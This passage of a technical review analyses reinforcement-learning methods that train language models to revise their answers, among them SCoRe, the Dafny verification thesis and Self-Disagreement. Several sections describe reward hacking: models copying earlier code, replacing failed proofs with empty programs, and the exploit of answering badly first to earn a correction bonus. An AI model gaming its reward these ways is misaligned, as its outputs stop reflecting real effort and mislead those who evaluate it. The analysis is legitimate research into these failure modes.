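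Giving the first attempt half credit stopped the degradation, but the model went back to repeating its code. The reward still favored a slightly worse first attempt, because lowering R1 by 0.01 would subtract 0.005 from the reward but could add the whole bonus of 0.1. The model didn't learn to exploit this, perhaps because it rarely produced such small improvements by chance.

With full credit for the first attempt (γ = 1), the model repeated its code on only 5.1% of charts. But its revisions improved 1.4% of charts and worsened another 1.4%, so most of its edits didn't change the score.

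### Why a bonus adds nothing to a shared first attempt

MM-ReCoder's shared stage is the case mentioned earlier in which GRPO's normalization cancels a SCoRe-style bonus. All eight revisions have the same R1, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra weight on R2. Here is an example with three revisions of a first attempt that scored 0.6:

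| Score of the revision | Reward with bonus, α = 10 | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.22 | +1.22 |

The comparison among revisions already rewards improvement on the first attempt, so there is nothing for the bonus to add.

MM-ReCoder's own bonus is a fixed amount for an improvement of any size, so it would cancel exactly only if answers scored 0 or 1. With graded scores, it would widen the gap between revisions just above and just below the first attempt's score without changing their order. The researchers report no run that used this bonus in the shared stage.

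### What the shared first attempt changes

Training only the second attempt can't by itself explain why the shared scheme worked, because Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemini that way in their plain run, without feedback, and it collapsed. The feedback can't explain it by itself either, because the joint runs had the same images and error messages. The examples of revision that the model saw before reinforcement learning weren't essential, since the two-stage method also worked without them, with an average change of +0.53.

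The more likely explanation is that GRPO compares different things in the two setups, although this is an inference from the update rule. In a joint group, the eight first programs differ in quality, and most of the variation in final scores may come from those differences. A copied program then receives a high advantage whenever the first attempt was good. With a shared first attempt, a copy receives one only if it scores better than the other revisions of the same program. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences among those revisions, which would have little effect in a joint group because the first programs differ more.

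The order of the stages mattered. Joint training followed by shared training left the model repeating its code almost half the time. The paper attributes this to a loss of entropy, which leaves too few different revisions to learn from. The chosen order also scored higher than two rounds of either scheme alone, so longer training doesn't explain its success.

Even in the best training run, most of the gain at the second attempt came from getting more programs to execute. The score rose by 2.3 points overall, but by only 0.55 on charts that rendered both times. An error message points directly to a fault, whereas to find one in a rendered chart, the model has to compare the image with the original.

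The final model was also trained on scores from a larger model that judged the images. Its score rose from 83.5 on the first attempt to 84.8 on the second, while a version trained on single attempts scored 84.3 with one program. The paper's text cites a rise from 84.3 to 86, but the first number is the single-attempt model's score and the second comes from an ablation run. Revision improved 7.3% of charts and worsened 4.5%. The researchers could easily see the difference in 76.5% of the improved charts. Further attempts helped less each time, and the fifth no longer raised the automatic score.

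### Dafny: empty answers instead of copied ones

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A programmer states what a function must do, and the checker tries to prove that the code always does it. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to fill in missing parts of Dafny programs.

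The model had up to four attempts. After a failure, it received the original problem, its latest program and the checker's error messages, but none of its earlier attempts. Success at attempt t earned a reward of 0.75 to the power t − 1, which is 1 at the first attempt and 0.42 at the fourth. A program that compiled but couldn't be proved correct earned 0.1, one that didn't compile earned 0, and tampering with the specification carried a penalty of 0.5.

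On problems held out from training, the share solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Almost none of these successes were repairs:

| | Training logs | Validation logs |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 800 | 320 |
| Solved | 256 | 90 |
| Solved at the first attempt | 242 (94.5% of solved) | 87 (96.7% of solved) |
| Solved after a failure | 14 | 3 |
| First attempt failed | 558 | 233 |
| Later shrank to empty or near-empty replacements | 293 (52.5% of failed) | Not measured |

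After a failed first attempt, the model found a correct program in 2.5% of the training episodes and 1.3% of the validation episodes. The average number of attempts fell from 3.86 to 3.14, which seems to be because more episodes ended after one attempt. In validation, 27% of episodes ended after one attempt and 72% failed four times, which gives an average of about 3.2. Tan instead reads the drop as a sign that the model was using its repair budget more efficiently.

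In one example, the first program had a reasonable loop, but the checker couldn't prove its invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every pass. The model's next attempt contained only a pair of braces, and the two after that were empty.

This failure differs from copying because the Dafny model discarded its program, whereas Gemini kept solutions that it could have improved. The Dafny model's answer change ratio and edit distance would look healthy at the second attempt. UFO's repetition penalty wouldn't catch the first empty replacement either, because the replacement would count as a new answer.

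Tan concludes that the model became better at writing programs in one go before it became reliable at repairing them. Training first taught it the required output format, then how to write code that compiles, and only later, to a smaller extent, how to write code that passes the checker. The thesis also points to a shortage of useful data. There were only 919 training problems, and GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a problem when all its samples fail or all succeed. If a sample succeeds with probability p, a group of K has mixed results with probability

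1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

The same reasoning may explain why repair lagged so far behind, though Tan doesn't apply it to repair. Successful repairs made up 1.8% of training episodes, so with four episodes per problem, only about 7% of groups would contain one.

The reward and the prompt may have added to the problem. A near-empty program that compiles gets the same 0.1 reward as a serious proof attempt that compiles but fails, and it is less likely to cause a compilation error. The reward can't be the whole explanation, because some of the empty replacements didn't compile and received nothing. Each prompt included only the model's latest program, so an empty replacement removed the earlier work from the next prompt.

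The thesis compares the 31.1% with 9.7% for a run on the same problems that allowed one attempt instead of four. But that run also used a 7-billion-parameter model and a different reward, and Tan warns against attributing the difference to the feedback. In the validation logs, first attempts alone solved 27.2% of problems, so the three further attempts added less than one percentage point.

One of the few real repairs was to a function that finds the largest number in an array. The checker rejected the first program because its loop invariant was too weak to prove the final result. On the fourth attempt, the model split the invariant into two claims, that the number occurs in the part of the array searched so far and that nothing in that part exceeds it, and the checker accepted the program.

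## Self-Disagreement: SCoRe retrained and tested against counterarguments

"Try again" feedback is always right, because the model sees it only after a wrong answer. A counterargument gives the model a reason to change its answer, which may be a bad reason. Abbasloo and Cheng, at Microsoft Research, trained two open models with SCoRe and tested whether they could tell good counterarguments from bad ones. SCoRe improved the models' first answers, but given the same outside counterarguments, the trained models gave up right answers about as often as the untrained ones. Their own method, Self-Disagreement, did much better on this test, though the test closely resembles its training.

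### SCoRe on two open models

The two models were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng kept SCoRe's original instruction to look for an error, changing only the part about answer format. They used Stage I for the first half of training and Stage II for the second half. Their version kept the penalty on first attempts, which the PAG study's version may have left out. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, whereas Kumar and colleagues reported one run per method.

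The training questions came from eight datasets covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the model before training it, and kept the question only if more than 5% and at most 60% of the answers were right. This left 476 of 2,629 questions. The researchers wanted questions hard enough that the model would often have a mistake to correct. This filter should also make collapse less likely, because copying first answers earns little reward when many of them are wrong.

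Qwen trained for 250 steps and Gemma for 100, compared with 3,000 for Gemini in mathematics. With 128 questions per step and eight samples per question, Qwen produced 256,000 episodes, about a sixth of Gemini's 1.5 million, and Gemma produced about 102,000. First attempts earned a reward only in Stage II, which lasted 125 steps for Qwen and 50 for Gemma.

### Arguing with its own answer

In a Self-Disagreement episode, the model first answers the question. The same model then receives the question and answer in a separate context, with an instruction to argue against the answer even if it seems correct. Finally, the model reads the counterargument in the original conversation, states whether the counterargument's answer is correct, and gives its own final answer. The prompt attributes the counterargument to "one other agent".

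The model never sees the reference answer, so the counterargument can be right or wrong. In training on Qwen, the counterargument reached the right answer in 43% of cases where the first answer was right and in 38% of cases where the first answer was wrong. The mere existence of a counterargument therefore gave the model little information, so the model had to judge the content.

The algorithm updates the model on its two answers and its ruling, but never on the counterargument, so it can't directly reward the model for writing weak objections to its own answers. Updates to the shared weights could still change the counterarguments the model writes, so Abbasloo and Cheng also tested the trained models against counterarguments from other models.

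The comparison covered SCoRe, Self-Disagreement and three simpler kinds of training, all using the same questions. The first rewarded a single answer. The second had the model review its answer and rewarded the revised one, with a penalty for abandoning a right answer. The third also had the model judge its own answer and rewarded that judgment.

### Better first answers, smaller losses

The table gives average accuracy on nine public benchmarks. Each model wrote a counterargument to its own first answer and then gave a final answer.

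| Model | Training | First answer | Final answer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3% | 50.0% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answer | 54.1% | 50.1% | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Revision | 54.2% | 50.8% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Revision with ruling | 54.9% | 52.4% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 27.0% | 19.9% | −7.1 |
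| Gemma-2 9B | Single answer | 37.0% | 23.1% | −13.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Revision | 36.9% | 28.5% | −8.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Revision with ruling | 37.1% | 29.3% | −7.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% | −1.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 36.9% | 37.8% | +0.9 |

On Qwen, SCoRe's first answers were almost as accurate as Self-Disagreement's. On Gemma, they were about four points less accurate than those of the other trained models. Their accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points across SCoRe's three seeds, compared with at most 0.5 for the others. On one benchmark, SAT mathematics, SCoRe's standard deviation was 10.8 points. Accuracy was probably lower because Stage I holds first attempts back and Gemma had only 50 steps to catch up. Formatting may also explain some of the gap, since SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma broke the required format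 about 5% of the time during training, compared with under 2% elsewhere.

On both models, SCoRe's final answers were still more accurate than those of every other method except Self-Disagreement. It beat untrained Gemma by 11.6 points, 5.9 from better first answers and 5.7 from losing less accuracy afterwards. On Qwen the advantage was 3.2 points, 2.0 from better first answers and 1.2 from smaller losses.

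These gains also lasted under repeated challenges. On a separate set of 327 questions, Abbasloo and Cheng had each model argue against its current answer three times. SCoRe-trained Gemma was correct after all three rounds on 26.0% of questions, compared with 6.5% for untrained Gemma and 48.1% after Self-Disagreement. On Qwen, SCoRe reached 52.9%, little better than the untrained model's 50.2%.

The model writes the counterargument itself, without access to the answer key, so this is still intrinsic self-correction. Even Self-Disagreement's final answers were only 0.3 and 0.9 points better than its first ones. Most of its advantage over the other methods came from avoiding a loss of accuracy during revision, which a user could also avoid by taking the first answer.

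### The same counterargument for every model

When each model argues against its own answers, training changes both the model's decision and the arguments it has to judge. To separate these effects, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of a model the untrained model's first answer and a counterargument from an outside model, either Gemini-3.8-flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. Each version then wrote only the final answer.

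They then looked at the questions where only the first answer or only the counterargument was right. The model should keep its first answer if that was right and switch if the counterargument was right. Each cell of the table gives the share of right first answers that the model kept, followed by the share of wrong ones that it replaced with the right answer.

| Model and challenger | Untrained | SCoRe | Self-Disagreement |
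|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini-3.8-flash | 30.6% / 97.0% | 26.9% / 98.4% | 78.0% / 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% / 90.6% | 24.6% / 91.7% | 62.6% / 70.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Gemini-3.8-flash | 7.2% / 98.5% | 7.9% / 98.1% | 63.1% / 75.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% / 94.8% | 10.0% / 94.8% | 44.8% / 80.3% |

A model that always accepted the counterargument would score 0% and 100%. Untrained Gemma scored close to this, and SCoRe barely changed its scores. SCoRe-trained Qwen kept slightly fewer right answers than untrained Qwen against Gemini's counterarguments, and slightly more against Claude's. Over all questions, including those outside this comparison, SCoRe changed final accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.4 points relative to the untrained model, while Self-Disagreement raised it by 6 to 14 points.

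If a test uses only wrong answers, frequent yielding looks like successful correction. *Who Flips?* (2026) has the opposite limitation because it challenges models only on questions they answered correctly, so a model that never changed an answer would look ideal. Such a test would miss a drawback of Self-Disagreement, which lowered yielding on wrong answers from 97.0% to 73.4% on Qwen against Gemini.

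Abbasloo and Cheng therefore checked whether the method had only made models stubborn. They biased the untrained model's final answer towards its first one until it switched as rarely as the Self-Disagreement model. On Gemma, the biased model's average of holding and yielding rates was still lower than the trained model's, by 10.4 points against Gemini and 7.0 points against Claude. On Qwen, the gaps were 17.7 and 9.9 points, although the researchers had to use stronger biases than planned. At the same rate of switching, the trained models were better at choosing which answers to change.

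In their results, persuasion-balanced training (PBT), an earlier method for teaching models when to accept persuasion, mainly made the model more likely to keep its answers, right or wrong. The released PBT model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, kept its right answers 15.1 percentage points more often than the untrained model but gave up its wrong ones 14.7 points less often, so the average of the two rates hardly changed.

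### When neither side has the answer

Adopting someone else's right answer is easier than finding one. The 327-question test measures the two separately by sorting each exchange according to who was right. Every model started from its own first answers and faced 17 challengers, including the untrained models and its own critique. The table shows how often Qwen ended with a right answer.

| First answer | Counterargument | Untrained | SCoRe | Self-Disagreement |
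|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 53.3% | 49.1% | 88.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 84.1% | 86.1% | 53.3% |
| Right | Right | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.5% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The last row most resembles repair in the earlier experiments, because the model has to find an answer that nobody has given it. No training method made much difference there. On Gemma the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.1% with SCoRe and 3.8% with Self-Disagreement. Part of that fall may come from better first answers, which leave harder questions in this row.

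Self-Disagreement raised Qwen's overall accuracy on this test by 12.3 points, from 63.5% to 75.8%. Multiplying each rate by the share of exchanges it covers shows that keeping right answers more often against wrong counterarguments added about 15 points, while yielding less often to right counterarguments subtracted about 7. Exchanges in which both sides were right added most of the rest, and new repairs added less than a tenth of a point. Most of SCoRe's gain on MATH also came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

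Abbasloo and Cheng also split each method's gain into a part from meeting easier situations, such as more correct first answers, and a part from handling the same situations better. For SCoRe, the second part was −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma, compared with +11.1 and +14.8 for Self-Disagreement.

SCoRe did slightly better in a further version of the test, in which every model received the untrained model's first answers and the counterarguments written against them. SCoRe-trained Gemma held 31.9% of right answers, up from 24.8%, and yielded as often as before. SCoRe may therefore have taught Gemma to tell right answers from wrong ones a little better, though far less than Self-Disagreement did, after which Gemma held 89.4% of right answers.

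### Is the test fair to SCoRe?

The Self-Disagreement model was trained throughout on counterarguments in the same format as the test, while SCoRe's training included none. The Self-Disagreement model therefore unsurprisingly handled them better, and the result doesn't show that SCoRe fails at the task it trains for.

Abbasloo and Cheng don't report the accuracy of SCoRe's second attempt after SCoRe's own instruction, so we can't tell whether these models learned to repair answers as Gemini did or whether their answer change ratio collapsed. The study does show that whatever they learned transferred poorly to outside counterarguments.

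The unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the failure. In the main test, every model had to judge the counterargument before answering, which SCoRe's training did not require. When the researchers removed that requirement, Qwen models trained without counterarguments lost 4.9 to 6.2 points of final accuracy, and no Gemma model trained that way clearly improved.

Practice at being challenged explains part of Self-Disagreement's advantage. In one control, the researchers replaced every counterargument with the same passage, which called the solution insufficiently rigorous but named no error. Training on this passage raised Qwen's average accuracy after a challenge by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. The control also removed any chance to learn from correct counterarguments, so the remaining 3.2 points reflect both the content of the objections and the rewards that depend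 on it. When a larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the counterarguments, the gain was 5.1 points, no better than when Qwen wrote its own.

Models can also give up right answers for reasons that have little to do with judgment. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a user objects to an answer without giving any argument. Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when its reply ran past a 1,024-token limit, compared with 12.4% when the reply was complete. Harder questions may produce longer replies, so the limit may not have caused the whole difference. Truncation probably matters less for Abbasloo and Cheng, who allowed 4,096 tokens and had very few unreadable final answers in training.

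The comparison also comes from researchers with a competing method, who chose the test and the length of training. They trained each model until its curve flattened, but a plateau after 125 steps of Stage II doesn't rule out later improvement. They did run three seeds and publish results that favor SCoRe. For example, on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Gemma's final answers were correct 16.1% of the time with SCoRe and 14.7% with Self-Disagreement. The finding that SCoRe transfers poorly is credible because it holds for two models and two outside challengers. The size of Self-Disagreement's advantage will remain less certain until someone trains SCoRe for longer or includes counterarguments in its episodes.

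### Does it pay to answer badly first?

Abbasloo and Cheng write that the exploit of answering badly to be rewarded for a correction "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they don't say which run or reward produced it. It would be wrong to assume that SCoRe, which uses per-turn credit, produced it.

Self-Disagreement does use cross-turn credit, with one reward for the whole episode:

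R = r1 + β × r2 + 0.4 × v − 0.5 × p

Here r2 scores the final answer, and v is 1 if the model ruled correctly on the counterargument. The multiplier β is normally 1, but is 2 if both the first answer and the counterargument were wrong. The penalty p is 1 if the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, or keeps a wrong answer after a correct counterargument. If the first answer or the ruling is badly formatted, the whole reward is −0.75.

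The following rewards assume that the model rules correctly on the counterargument.

| First answer | Counterargument | Reward if final answer is right | Reward if final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Right | Right | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Without the term r1, a model would earn 2.4 for going from wrong to right after a wrong counterargument and 1.4 for being right throughout. With r1 at full weight, both earn 2.4. A model that knows the answer and can defend it therefore gains nothing by withholding it, and loses a point by doing so whenever the counterargument turns out to be right. This reward is safer than the CoCoS setting γ = 0, at which being right throughout earned less than a correction.

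A tie between the two best outcomes doesn't settle what happens on average, because a model may fail to defend a right answer. If the counterargument is wrong and the model rules on it equally well in both cases, a wrong first answer earns more only if

repair rate > 0.25 + 0.75 × keep rate

Untrained Gemma kept 25.1% of its right answers against wrong counterarguments, so it would have needed to repair more than 44% of its wrong answers, but it repaired 10.1%. Untrained Qwen repaired 3.5%, well below its threshold of 65%. The next table averages over right and wrong counterarguments, using the rates from the 327-question test and leaving out the credit for rulings.

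| Model | Average reward after a right first answer | Average reward after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1.58 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Self-Disagreement | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2 9B, after Self-Disagreement | 1.89 | 0.22 |

The credit for rulings is at most 0.4, too little to reverse any of these gaps. The rates come from test questions, mostly with outside challengers, so the averages in training would have differed. Individual problems could also fall on the other side of the threshold.

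The published controls are consistent with this calculation. First-answer accuracy, the direct check, didn't fall during training and ended well above the untrained models'. Abbasloo and Cheng rightly treat this as a safeguard and not as evidence for their method, since first answers improved under every kind of training. They also checked whether the model was copying the counterargument's answer. It did so in 39% to 42% of cases when training rewarded correct rulings, compared with 69% when training rewarded only the first answer. But the copying check addresses a different shortcut, because a model could degrade its first answer without copying anything.

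One ablation comes closer to testing the exploit. It halved the weight on the first answer, kept the doubled reward for a final answer that neither side had supplied, and added 0.3 for a correction that the model made itself. When the counterargument was wrong, the model then earned 1.9 for being right throughout and 2.7 for going from wrong to right. Even so, first-answer accuracy after 150 steps was 70.6%, against 71.0% for the full method, a difference of one question in 327. This was a single run, but the result fits the low repair rates. The model so rarely found a right answer after two wrong ones that training had few chances to reinforce the exploit.
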